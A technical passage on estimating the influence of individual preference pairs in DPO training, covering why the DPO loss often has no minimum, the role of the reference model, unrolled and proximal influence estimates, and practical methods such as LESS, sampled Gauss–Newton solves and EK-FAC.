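The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but a DPO loss often has none. The loss of one pair, $-\log\sigma(m)$, is positive at every finite margin $m$ and falls towards 0 as the margin grows. If a model can rank every pair correctly and keep widening the margins, it can always lower the loss further.

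### Preferences that a model can fit perfectly

Suppose the margins are linear in the parameters and some direction $v$ raises all of them. Statisticians call such a dataset separable. Moving along $v$ brings the average loss arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite point reaches zero. In a large language model such a direction probably exists, at least to first order. If no pair's margin gradient $J_i$ is a linear combination of the others, some $v$ satisfies $J_i^\top v = 1$ for every pair, and moving along it raises every margin, including those of mislabelled pairs.

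*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators always prefer one answer to another, the model can fit their choices only with an infinite gap in reward. The optimal policy then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. Small samples make unanimous labels common even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three annotators will all agree 52% of the time. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so nearly every pair looks like a certain preference. The older pipeline is less affected because its reward model usually underfits such labels. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it loses this accidental regularisation.

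A minimum can exist when the data contain a conflict. Two annotators may disagree about the same pair, or the labels may form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Each margin is a difference of implicit rewards, so the three margins in a cycle sum to zero and can't all be positive. Pairs built from numerical ratings of each answer can't form a cycle within a prompt.

A model with too few parameters can also create a conflict. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe DPO as a projection of the true rewards onto those that the model can express, weighted by how often each comparison occurs. One of their examples has three answers and a single parameter $\theta$, which raises the logit of the second-best answer and lowers that of the best by the same amount. No value of $\theta$ ranks all three comparisons correctly.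 Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the data contain eight comparisons of the second-best answer with the worst and one of each of the other two kinds, all correctly labelled. The minimum is at $\theta \approx 0.85$, where the model prefers the second-best answer to the best. Removing one of the eight would move the model towards the right ranking, even though its label is correct.

In the separable case, the gradient and the curvature both shrink towards zero, and the margins grow roughly as the logarithm of training time. Late in a run, doubling the training time adds only about 0.7 to the margin of a pair that is unaffected by training on other pairs. Training continues until the developer stops it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as one practical defence against overfitting, but it also makes the final parameters depend on the stopping time.

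A tiny gradient therefore doesn't prove that a minimum exists. Moya and colleagues train their log-linear model on 1,000 comparisons, using Newton's method until the gradient norm is at most $10^{-10}$. Their objective is strictly convex, so it has at most one minimum, but strictly convex functions can have none. For example, $-\log\sigma(\theta)$ has no minimum, yet its gradient norm is below $10^{-10}$ once $\theta$ passes about 23. Without a penalty, a log-linear model's loss has a minimum only if some comparisons conflict.

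### Ten pairs, one of them opposed

A derivation with one parameter shows how much depends on a single conflicting label. Ten annotators compare the same two completions. Nine prefer A and one prefers B, and $\theta$ is the reward margin of A over B. The average loss is

$$L(\theta) = -0.9\log\sigma(\theta) - 0.1\log\sigma(-\theta),$$

which is lowest where $\sigma(\theta) = 0.9$. The minimum is $\hat\theta = \ln 9 = 2.197$, and the curvature there is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$.

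A pair that agrees with the majority has a gradient of −0.1, so the predicted effect of removing it is $\frac{1}{10}\times(-0.1)/0.09 = -0.111$. Retraining on the remaining eight votes against one gives $\ln 8 = 2.079$, a true change of −0.118. The pair that disagrees with the majority has a gradient of 0.9 and a predicted effect of +1.0. Removing it leaves nine unanimous pairs, so the loss has no minimum and the true change is unbounded.

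Training stops in practice, so the change is finite. The table assumes gradient descent from $\theta = 0$ with a very small learning rate, and training time is the learning rate times the number of steps. Removing the pair leaves the weights of the other nine pairs unchanged.

| Training time | $\theta$ with all ten pairs | Effect of removing the opposed pair, predicted at the final checkpoint | True effect |
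|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.64 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 2.18 | 0.99 | 1.56 |
| 500 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 3.90 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.00 | Unbounded |

The full run has almost converged by time 50, but an analyst could not tell from its loss curve that the effect of one pair was still growing. For an agreeing pair, the true effect is about −0.118 in every row.

When the loss has no minimum, the effect of removing a vote also depends on how one retrains. Suppose all ten votes agree and training stops at a margin of 3. If one removes a vote and retrains for the same number of *epochs*, training takes fewer steps and the margin ends about 0.11 lower. If one instead retrains for the same number of *steps*, averaging over the nine remaining votes, the margin is 3 again and the removal has no effect.

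### What the reference model contributes

DPO comes from an objective with a KL penalty, so one might expect the reference model to hold the trained model in place and supply a minimum. To see why it doesn't, separate the reference's part of the margin:

$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - c, \qquad c = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

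The reference model enters the loss only through $c$, a fixed number for each pair. Differentiating the margin removes $c$, so neither the margin's gradient $J$ nor its second derivative contains it. The reference model therefore affects the pair's gradient and Hessian only through their scalar weights, which depend on the margin $m$.

Suppose a trained model finds the two completions in a pair equally likely. If the reference model favoured the rejected one by 30 nats, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 3 and the sigmoid weight is 0.047. If the reference was indifferent, the margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5. The trained model and the text are identical, and so is the direction of the gradient, but the gradient is more than ten times as long. (This comparison holds the trained parameters fixed; a different reference would normally lead to different ones.)

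A penalty such as $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ would add $\lambda I$ to the Hessian and give every direction some curvature. The constant $c$ adds no such term, so if a direction changes no pair's margin, the DPO loss is flat along it, however far it leads from the reference. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) contrasts DPO with IPO on this point. IPO's quadratic loss discourages log-ratios from moving too far from the reference model's, but minimising the DPO loss on a finite dataset does not.

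### When the reference model depends on the preference data

The reference model often depends on the pair under study, although we have so far treated it as independent. For example, Gorbatovski and colleagues prepared the reference for their Pythia models by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred texts of the same dataset. A chosen completion then affects the final model both through the DPO loss and through the reference, which is the starting point for training and the source of every $c$.

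The usual score covers only the DPO loss. One can estimate the effect through the reference with a short derivation. If the margins are linear in the parameters and training starts at $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, then $m_j = J_j^\top(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$ for every pair. Each training step depends only on the displacement from the reference, so shifting the reference by $\delta$ shifts the final model by $\delta$ as well. This is true whether or not the loss has a minimum. To first order, removing the pair from both stages changes the measurement by

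$$\underbrace{\tfrac1N\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i}_{\text{through the DPO loss}} + \underbrace{\nabla f^\top\delta}_{\text{through the reference}}, \qquad \delta \approx -\tfrac1N H_{\text{SFT}}^{-1}\,g_w,$$

where $H_{\text{SFT}}$ is the Hessian of the supervised loss and $g_w$ is evaluated at the reference. The estimate of $\delta$ assumes that the supervised stage reached a minimum on the same $N$ chosen completions.

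How much the second term matters depends on the measurement $f$. If $f$ is the log-probability of a response, the whole term contributes to the total and can reverse its sign. If $f$ is a reward margin, the effect through the reference cancels because the trained model and the reference shift together. An analyst therefore has to decide whether "removing the pair" means removing it from DPO alone or from fine-tuning as well.

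Some methods change the reference model during DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues worry that a model that has started to assign lower probabilities to chosen responses may be unable to recover once the curvature has vanished. They therefore update the reference, either by copying the current model into it every $\tau$ steps or by mixing in a fraction $\alpha$ of the current parameters at each step. With Llama 3, these updates improved DPO's win rate on Arena-Hard by 9.5 points.

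Copying the current model into the reference resets every margin to 0 and every sigmoid weight to one half. If training converges before each copy in the ten-pair example, each phase adds $\ln 9$ to the log-ratio measured from the original reference (in units of $\beta$), so the total grows without limit even though one pair opposes the rest. After four phases, removing an agreeing pair changes the total by $4 \times (-0.118) = -0.47$. A score computed at the end with the latest reference predicts −0.111 because it covers only the last phase.

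Gradual updates have a similar effect. Among the values of $\alpha$ that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried on Pythia 2.8B, 0.5 to 0.6 worked particularly well. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the reference trails the model by less than one typical step, so each pair's weight stays close to one half throughout training. No fixed loss describes such training, so an influence estimate has to follow the updates.

### Losses that do have a minimum

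One remedy is to train with *conservative DPO*, a different loss that treats each label as wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) gives this loss as $1-\varepsilon$ times the DPO loss for the recorded label plus $\varepsilon$ times the loss for the opposite label. Each pair then has the gradient already derived for random label noise, which is zero at $m = \ln\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gradient is again zero at $m = \ln 9$, where the curvature weight is again 0.09, as if each pair had nine votes for the recorded label and one against.

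This gives every pair a finite target, but the influence score can still fail. If the model is flexible enough to put every pair exactly on its target, every pair's gradient is zero, so every influence score is zero too. But if no other pair affects a given pair's margin, retraining from the reference without that pair leaves its margin at 0 instead of 2.197. The old parameters still minimise the new loss, but so do many other settings, and retraining stops at one of those instead.

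IPO has the same weakness in a flexible network, because its gradient also vanishes when a pair reaches its target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that a unique policy minimizes IPO's population loss when every answer has a free logit, but many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same policy. A penalty on the distance from the reference parameters makes the minimum unique if the margins are linear. All these scores describe a model trained with the altered loss, so they don't repair a score for a model already trained with plain DPO.

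### Proximal objectives

The damped Gauss–Newton score can be applied to an existing checkpoint, and it has an exact meaning of its own. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that when the Hessian is singular, the classical question of how the minimum moves has no unique answer. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) therefore replaces it with a question about the *proximal Bregman response function*. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, write out the objective for next-token training. With the reward margin as the output, the DPO version is

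$$\frac1N\sum_j D\big(m_j(\theta), m_j^s\big) + \epsilon\,\ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2,$$

$$D(m, m^s) = -\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(m^s) + \sigma(-m^s)(m - m^s).$$

Here $\theta^s$ is the final checkpoint and $m_j^s$ are its margins. $D$ is a Bregman divergence, the gap between the loss and its tangent line at $m^s$. For the logistic loss, it equals the KL divergence between the old and new label probabilities, $\sigma(m^s)$ and $\sigma(m)$. The objective replaces each recorded label with the probability that the final checkpoint assigns to it.

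At $\epsilon = 0$ the checkpoint is a minimum by construction, wherever training stopped. The Hessian there is exactly $G + \lambda I$, because the slope of $D$ is zero, which removes the margin-curvature term. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains for the general case that the damped Gauss–Newton score is then the exact influence for a different object rather than an approximation. The argument requires the loss to be convex in the output, so for DPO the output should be the margin rather than the token logits.

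The resulting score predicts how the finished model would change if one reduced a pair's weight while keeping the model's other predictions and its parameters near their current values. This is a reasonable quantity to estimate for a checkpoint, but it differs from the effect of training without the pair, and the two can diverge most where DPO has pushed margins far from zero.

### Further training from the final model

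Someone who downloads a DPO model may have no intermediate checkpoints and no training code. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that such a person can measure the model's sensitivity to a training example but can't recover the example's contribution to training. As their standard for sensitivity, they train the final model further, once on all the data and once without the example, and compare the results. Subtracting the result of the run on all the data removes the change that any extra training would cause in an unconverged model. They also average over random orderings of the data.

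Several familiar scores approximate this comparison. If one keeps only first derivatives, the score is the inner product of the measurement gradient and the pair's loss gradient, which amounts to replacing $H$ with a multiple of the identity. If one keeps the curvature, the formula gains a term that the classical score lacks. Let $\Delta$ be the parameter change from further training on all the data. For DPO with the Gauss–Newton matrix, substituting into their formula gives a parameter change on removal of

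$$-\frac1N(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\Big[\sigma(-m) - \sigma(m)\sigma(-m)\,J^\top\Delta\Big]J.$$

The bracket is the first-order estimate of the sigmoid weight after further training, since $J^\top\Delta$ is the predicted growth in the pair's margin. If a pair has a margin of 1 and further training would raise it by 0.5, the bracket is 0.17 instead of 0.27. The classical score sets $\Delta$ to zero, which is least accurate when training on a separable dataset is stopped early, while every margin is still rising.

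Wei and colleagues compared eight gradient-based methods with the results of further training on tabular, image and sentiment data, leaving the extra term out of all of them. The inner-product score matched those results well at first, but less well as training continued. Influence functions based on curvature kept their accuracy for longer but never matched as well as the inner product did at its best. All the methods did much worse on images and text than on tables. These results favour the inner product for predicting the effect of a few more DPO steps, which may be all that a user with only the final checkpoint needs.

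### Estimates that follow the training run

With intermediate checkpoints one can estimate what happened in the original run. The simplest method adds up inner products:

$$\frac1N\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t).$$

This is the earlier sum over a pair's own gradient steps, applied to the measurement, with the sign set to give the effect of removing the pair. It requires no minimum and no matrix inverse, but it treats each step's effect as permanent. If later pairs would have moved the model to the same place anyway, the sum overstates the effect of removal.

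Differentiating through the whole run accounts for those later steps. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give a recursion for $r_t$, the derivative of the parameters with respect to a reduction in one example's weight. For full-batch DPO it becomes

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,r_t - \eta_t\,\sigma(-m_t)\,J_t,$$

starting from $r_0 = 0$, and the predicted effect of removal on the parameters is $r_T/N$. The last term is the missing push from the pair at step $t$. The factor in front of $r_t$ describes how the other pairs shrink or amplify an earlier difference. If the reference also depends on the pair, $r_0$ is no longer zero, and each step needs another term for the change in the constants $c_j$.

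In the ten-pair example, this method predicts that removing the opposed pair raises $\theta$ by 0.39 at a training time of 10. The true effect is 0.43, and the final-checkpoint score is 0.62. At a time of 50 it predicts 0.95 against a true 1.56, and at 500 it predicts 1.00 against 3.90. The method handles early stopping correctly, but it uses a derivative at the original weights, which doesn't capture that removing the last opposed pair makes the data separable.

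*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that unrolled differentiation can also capture the effect of batch order. *MAGIC* (2025) computes the derivative through the training run exactly and reports near-exact predictions on standard metrics. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) proposes SOURCE, a version that takes less compute because it divides the run into segments and treats the gradients and Hessians as stationary within each.

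A single segment shows how training time can take over the role of damping. With a constant Hessian and learning rate, summing the recursion over $K$ steps gives, along a direction with curvature $h$, a multiplier on the pair's gradient of

$$\frac{1 - (1-\eta h)^K}{h}.$$

When the curvature $h$ is large, this factor is close to $1/h$, as in the classical influence function. When $h$ is small, it is close to $\eta K$, as in a plain sum of gradients. With $\eta K = 50$, a curvature of 0.09 gives about 11.0, compared with 11.1 for the full inverse, while a curvature of 0.001 gives about 49, compared with 1,000. The transition occurs near $h = 1/(\eta K)$, so stopping early acts much like damping with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$. For DPO, choosing $\lambda$ this way is more principled than using a fixed fraction of the largest eigenvalue.

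SOURCE did especially well on networks that had not converged or had been trained in several stages. Both conditions apply to a model after supervised fine-tuning and a short DPO run. SOURCE's training segments would have to be short at the start of the DPO run, when the sigmoid weights change fastest.

### Pairs with high leverage

The classical score also keeps the curvature fixed when it removes a pair, although the curvature that pair contributed should be removed too. *Rescaled Influence Functions* corrects this. Its score is one Newton step on the loss without the example, starting from the full model's parameters. In logistic regression, each example adds curvature in only one direction, so the correction divides the classical score by $1-h_i$. Here $h_i$ is the example's leverage, which is its share of the curvature along its own direction. The DPO loss has the same form when the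 margins are linear, with $J_i$ as the features.

In the ten-pair example, every pair has a leverage of 0.1. For removing an agreeing pair, the rescaled estimate is −0.123, slightly closer to the true effect of −0.118 than the classical estimate of −0.111. Rescaling does not help for the opposed pair, where the estimate is 1.11 but the true effect is unbounded.

The gain is far greater when a pair has its own direction and there is a penalty on distance from the reference. The classical score understates the effect of removing such a pair by a factor of $1 + m\,\sigma(m)$, which is nearly five at a margin of 4. The leverage correction equals this factor, so the rescaled score gives the true drop of $m$. The correction is exact because only the quadratic penalty remains after the pair is removed, and one Newton step minimises a quadratic. Without a penalty, the leverage is 1, so the correction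 divides by zero and the score has no finite value, which is a useful warning that nothing else constrains the pair.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* tests the correction on logistic regression with mild regularisation, using fixed features of images, emails and sounds and removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The classical score usually underestimated the effect of removing examples, while the rescaled score was close to the true effect. The difference between the scores was largest when there were few examples relative to the number of features, and it disappeared under strong regularisation. In one experiment, a training photograph of a car was labelled "truck", and the classical score underestimated how much removing it would change the prediction for that image. The classical score may similarly underestimate the influence of a mislabelled preference pair that a large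 model has memorised.

A group's score is still the sum of its members' scores, but this sum leaves out interactions between members. The paper's accuracy theorem requires a convex loss with a minimum and examples whose gradients mostly point in different directions. Preference pairs that share a completion violate the last condition.

### Averages over random seeds

Two DPO runs on identical data can give different models because the batch order changes and the initial values of a LoRA adapter may change too. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define influence as a change in the distribution of trained models. This change can be measured by the shift in a measurement's mean or variance, or by a distance between the original and changed distributions. In a small regression example, one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing a different point hardly moved the average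 but made the predictions much more uncertain.

They argue that this noise explains many failures to predict the effect of removing one example. Suppose removing a pair changes a margin by 0.01 and the margin varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even making the difference twice its standard error would take about 20,000 independent runs with the pair and 20,000 without it. Reusing the same seeds does not reliably fix this, because a small change in the data can send training to a different region of parameter space. For image classifiers, removing the 5,000 examples with the most harmful scores averaged over ten seeds improved accuracy more than removing a set chosen separately for each seed.

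Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that differentiating through a long training run leads to the classical influence function, plus a component in the Hessian's flat directions. The loss need not be convex, but the parameters and their derivatives must stay bounded, and training must converge to a local minimum. DPO on separable data violates both conditions because the margins grow for as long as training continues. Averaging over seeds makes a DPO influence estimate less noisy, but it doesn't make training converge to a minimum.

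### Which of these methods researchers have applied to DPO

Zhang and colleagues present their inner-product score as an approximation to leaving a pair out, but in Wei and colleagues' terms it is the first-order estimate of the effect of further training. That suits Zhang and colleagues' purpose, which is to choose pairs to train on next. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) applies approximate influence scores to supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and DPO to explain changes in a model's trustworthiness, using a separate loss for each stage. It finds DPO the easier case because the preference loss applies directly to the language model. In the older pipeline, a reinforcement-learning stage comes between the comparisons and the final model, so the paper scores the reward model instead.

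Moya and colleagues treat curvature most thoroughly. Their log-linear experiment meets the classical assumptions. For language models they use the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, so those scores estimate the proximal response described above. Two other papers apply influence functions to preference pairs, but only for reward models. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) filters out noisy pairs, and *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* uses specially built validation sets, such as one of concise answers, to find pairs that reward length. Reward models can also be trained on separable data, but their loss has no reference term.

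No published work appears to have tested rescaled influence functions, differentiation through the whole run, or distributional attribution on DPO. Of the three methods, differentiation through the run fits a typical DPO job best, because the job is short, starts from a known checkpoint and stops before the loss levels off.

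## Computing influence scores for a preference dataset

Computing an influence score requires the gradient of a measurement, so an analyst first has to express the behaviour under study as a number. Two measurements of what looks like the same behaviour can produce very different rankings of the same preference pairs.

### Choosing the measurement

The average DPO loss on held-out pairs suits a general question, such as which training pairs make the model worse at ranking answers. Zhang and colleagues use 3,000 held-out pairs for this. Averaging over such a broad set is bad for detecting rare behaviours. If ten of the 3,000 pairs concern insults, and all the gradients are about the same length, those ten contribute a third of a percent of the average gradient.

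A narrower validation set makes it easier to find training labels that reward a particular trait. To find labels that reward length, *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* uses 2,629 pairs whose chosen answers are helpful and short. For sycophancy, it uses 171 pairs whose chosen answers are helpful and free of flattery. The paper's scores have the opposite sign to the ones here. Even with a narrow set, the scores can't show that a chosen answer has become less likely if the rejected answer's likelihood has fallen further.

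If the behaviour amounts to preferring one kind of answer, one can measure the margin of a contrast pair, two answers to the same prompt that differ only in the attribute of interest. Moya and colleagues pair hotel descriptions that agree on price, distance and star rating but differ in seven irrelevant fields, such as lobby size. In a second task they pair a safe answer that contains small blue diamonds with the same answer without them. Both answers in a pair are equally good, so the ideal margin is zero, and its sign depends only on which answer comes first. They therefore average the squared margin over 500 such pairs:

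$$E = \frac{1}{M}\sum_q m_q^2, \qquad \nabla E = \frac{2}{M}\sum_q m_q J_q.$$

This isolates one attribute, but someone has to know what the attribute is and be able to change it alone. The squared margin, $E$, also need not track accuracy. When Moya and colleagues added 2,000 ties and continued training an existing hotel model, its accuracy on pairs with uninformative irrelevant fields rose from 73.4% to 86.9%, but $E$ also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. A new model trained on the same data had an accuracy of 95.8% and an $E$ of 0.48.

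Squaring also makes it riskier to add up scores. If removing a group of pairs moves one contrast margin from 2 to 1, its square falls by 3, but the first-order estimate is 4. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a term from the measurement's second derivatives, which corrects the predicted fall to 3 in this example. The correction matters most for near-duplicates, whose effects are all in the same direction.

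The log-probability of an observed response, such as a particular insult, shows a change in absolute probability, but only for that exact string. A training pair can make that insult less likely while making ten paraphrases of it more likely. The log-probability can also rise for reasons unrelated to insults, such as a general shift towards verse.

Often the quantity of interest is a rate. In the Goodfire study of OLMo 2, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers in 7.6% of samples when a harmless formatting instruction followed a harmful request. The gradient of such a rate has a simple form, which the following derivation gives. Let $p$ be the probability of a harmful answer to one prompt, and let $\bar g_h$ and $\bar g_s$ be the average gradients of the log-probability over harmful and harmless samples. Then $\nabla p = p\,\bar g_h$. Log-probability gradients average to zero over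 the model's own samples, so $p\,\bar g_h + (1-p)\,\bar g_s = 0$, and therefore

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(\bar g_h - \bar g_s).$$

The rate's gradient is thus a contrast between harmful and harmless answers, provided that both come from the model under study. At a rate of 7.6%, a hundred samples give about eight harmful answers to average over. Xiao and Aranguri use a similar contrast that takes less compute. For each of 150 prompts, they pair one harmful response, marked as chosen, with one harmless response and measure the DPO loss on these pairs.

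### The gradient of one pair

A preference pair takes two forward passes, one for each completion, but yields a single gradient. Backpropagating $\beta(\log\pi_w - \log\pi_l)$ instead of the loss gives the margin gradient $J$, which can be stored with the margin $m$. The same $J$ works for removing the pair, flipping its label or relabeling it as a tie, because these changes differ only in the scalar that multiplies $J$. If memory is limited, one can process the completions separately and subtract the rejected completion's gradient from the preferred one's.

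The reference model is needed only to compute $m$, which uses its log-probabilities for the two responses in each pair. These never change, so caching them saves two forward passes per pair at every checkpoint. For the 378,341 preference pairs used to train OLMo 2, the cache holds about 757,000 numbers, or 3 megabytes. Moya and colleagues use LoRA, so they don't need a second copy of the model because they can switch off the adapter to get the reference model.

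A wrong cached value changes a pair's sigmoid weight but not its direction, so the error is easy to miss. Low numerical precision can cause such errors. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers near −300 are 2 apart, so rounding can shift a completion's log-probability by up to 1 nat. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 1-nat shift moves the margin by 0.1, which changes the weight by about 10% at large margins. Summing and storing the log-probabilities in 32 bits avoids the problem.

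Length also affects influence scores, because a completion's gradient is a sum over tokens. The gradient's norm would grow with the square root of the number of tokens if the token gradients pointed in unrelated directions, and in proportion to that number if they all pointed the same way. A pair with 400 differing tokens would therefore have a margin gradient with two to four times the norm of a pair with 100. This effect is at least partly real, since the DPO loss also sums over tokens and longer pairs produce larger updates during gradient descent.

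Cosine similarity removes the effect by dividing each gradient by its norm. But the sigmoid weight is a scalar factor in the same gradient, so it cancels too:

$$\frac{-\sigma(-m)J}{\|\sigma(-m)J\|} = -\frac{J}{\|J\|}.$$

Ranking pairs by cosine similarity ignores gradient magnitude, so a pair with a margin of 4 scores the same as one with a margin of −4 if their gradients point in the same direction. The score measures only gradient alignment and no longer estimates the effect of removing the pair.

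Scores that use inverse curvature depend less on gradient length. If a pair's gradient $J$ is orthogonal to every other pair's, the undamped prediction for its own margin doesn't depend on the length of $J$. Damping reintroduces some dependence because the relative damping $d = N\lambda/\|J\|^2$ is lower for longer gradients. At a margin of 4, doubling the length of $J$ reduces $d$ from 0.05 to 0.0125 and raises the predicted drop in the margin from 0.27 to 0.60.

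The gradients should cover the parameters that DPO trained. If training changed only a LoRA adapter, gradients for the frozen weights describe changes that training could not make. Doubling the adapter's factor $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the model unchanged but halves the gradient for $B$ and doubles the gradient for $A$, which changes a plain dot product between gradients. An exact inverse of an invertible Gauss–Newton matrix would compensate for this, but a damped inverse does so only partly.

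### The gradient dot product

The estimator that needs the least computation replaces the Hessian with the identity. It takes a checkpoint, the cached reference values and a set of queries. It computes $\nabla f$ once, averaged over the queries, and then computes the score $\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^\top\nabla\ell_i$ for each training pair. The scale of the scores is arbitrary because the identity replaces an unknown curvature, so only their signs and order are usable.

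Zhang and colleagues timed this on one H100 GPU. With Llama-3.2-1B, computing the gradients for 3,000 validation pairs took almost four hours, and scoring 5,000 training pairs took another six, or about 4.4 seconds per training pair. At that speed, scoring all the OLMo 2 pairs would take 19 days. (The paper labels its throughput figures for this method "pair/sec", but they are in seconds per pair.) Zhang and colleagues call the result the exact influence function, although it is exact only for an identity Hessian.

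When there is only one measurement, individual gradients turn out to be unnecessary. The following shortcut is a derivation. For any vector $v$, the product $v^\top J_i$ is the rate at which pair $i$'s margin changes as the parameters move along $v$, so

$$v^\top J_i \approx \frac{m_i(\theta + \epsilon v) - m_i(\theta - \epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}.$$

Setting $v = \nabla f$ gives the dot product. Each pair needs four forward passes and no backward pass, and many pairs can share a batch. The step $\epsilon$ has to be small enough for the margin to change linearly but large enough that rounding doesn't erase the difference, so bfloat16 requires care. The loss-difference score of Zhang and colleagues is a coarser version that uses a second trained model instead of the small shift.

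### LESS adapted to DPO

Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's averaged gradient by the root of its average square. A parameter with typical gradients of 0.01 then moves about as far per step as one with typical gradients of 1. A plain dot product ignores this and lets the second parameter dominate. LESS, which Xia and colleagues introduced for choosing instruction-tuning data, includes Adam's scaling. Xiao and Aranguri adapted it to DPO as follows:

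1. Train a LoRA adapter with the DPO loss on a random 5% of the pairs, about 19,000, for four epochs. The adapter has rank 128 and a scaling factor of 512.
2. At several checkpoints, compute the DPO gradient of every training pair with respect to the adapter, apply Adam's scaling, and compress the result to 8,192 numbers by random projection.
3. Compute gradients for the 150 validation pairs, with the harmful response as the chosen one.
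4. Compare each training gradient with the validation gradients and average the scores over the checkpoints.

The output ranks all 378,341 pairs by how strongly they favour the harmful responses. Computing it took 128 H100-hours, or 1.2 seconds per pair, and cost $320. Zhang and colleagues needed much more time per pair for a far smaller model, so the implementation matters at least as much as the formula.

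Random projection approximately preserves inner products. With 8,192 dimensions, the error in a cosine similarity near zero has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or 0.011. Among 378,341 unrelated pairs, a few would reach 0.05 from this noise alone at a single checkpoint, so weak similarities at the top of a ranking may be noise. The compressed gradients take 32 kilobytes per pair in 32-bit precision, or about 12 gigabytes per checkpoint. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* compresses gradients less, from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes per pair. It shuffles the coordinates, applies one random projection and sums the values in equal bins.

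The 5% sample can skew the raw scores in a way specific to DPO. The adapter was trained on the sampled pairs up to four times and never on the others, so the sampled pairs probably have larger margins and smaller sigmoid weights. If two similar pairs have margins of 2 and 0.5 only because one of them was in the sample, their weights are 0.12 and 0.38, which makes their raw scores differ by a factor of about three. Recording $J$ and $m$ separately would let an analyst take the margin from the real DPO model instead.

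### The sampled Gauss–Newton solve

Moya and colleagues include the curvature of the DPO loss itself. Their language-model experiments train LoRA adapters of rank 16 on Llama-3.2-1B. These have about 11 million parameters, so the full Gauss–Newton matrix would have more than $10^{14}$ entries. They estimate it from $n = 1{,}000$ random training pairs and never write it out:

1. For each sampled pair, compute $J_i$ and multiply it by $\sqrt{\sigma(m_i)\sigma(-m_i)}$. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix $D$, so that $G = D^\top D/n$.
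2. Compute the small matrix $DD^\top$, which has 1,000 rows and columns. Divided by $n$, it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $G$. Set the damping $\alpha$ to 5% of the largest.
3. Solve $(DD^\top + n\alpha I)\,\xi = D\,\nabla f$ for $\xi$.
4. Set $v = \frac{1}{\alpha}\big(\nabla f - D^\top\xi\big)$.
5. Score each candidate pair as $\frac{1}{N}v^\top\nabla\ell_i$.

Steps 3 and 4 use the Woodbury identity, which reduces inverting a huge matrix to inverting a small one when the huge matrix is a low-rank matrix plus a multiple of the identity. The vector $v$ is exactly $(G+\alpha I)^{-1}\nabla f$. It doesn't depend on the candidate, so it only has to be computed once for the whole dataset, and each further pair takes no more computation than in the dot-product method. A second measurement needs a new $v$ but can reuse $D$ and $DD^\top$. The main resource required is memory, about 23 gigabytes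 for $D$ in bfloat16.

In the step 4 formula, the score is the dot product divided by $\alpha$, minus a correction in at most 1,000 directions. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda_k$, the correction multiplies the contribution by $\alpha/(\lambda_k+\alpha)$. With $\alpha$ at 5% of the largest eigenvalue, this shrinks a contribution at most 21-fold, and it barely changes contributions along directions with curvature far below $\alpha$.

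Other solvers avoid storing $D$. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* uses the conjugate gradient method, which finds $v$ by repeatedly multiplying trial vectors by the curvature matrix. This method can use every training pair instead of a sample, but each multiplication then takes a full pass over the data.

DataInf, the method behind the reward-model scores in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, replaces the inverse of an average by an average of inverses:

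$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i\left(I - \frac{v_iv_i^\top}{\lambda + v_i^\top v_i}\right), \qquad v_i = \nabla\ell_i.$$

DataInf needs only dot products between gradients, so it is fast. Its approximation is least accurate for directions that appear in only one pair's gradient. Only one term of the sum shrinks such a direction, so the average differs from $1/\lambda$ by at most a fraction $1/n$, and DataInf in effect reduces to a dot product for these pairs.

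### EK-FAC and TRAK

EK-FAC uses curvature from all directions within each layer. It first estimates each layer's eigenvectors and the curvature along them from a sample of pairs, drawing preference labels rather than tokens from the model. To score pairs, it rotates $\nabla f$ into the eigenvector basis, divides each coordinate by its curvature plus damping, rotates the result back, and takes its dot product with each pair's gradient. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* combines EK-FAC with low-rank projection to reduce computation further.

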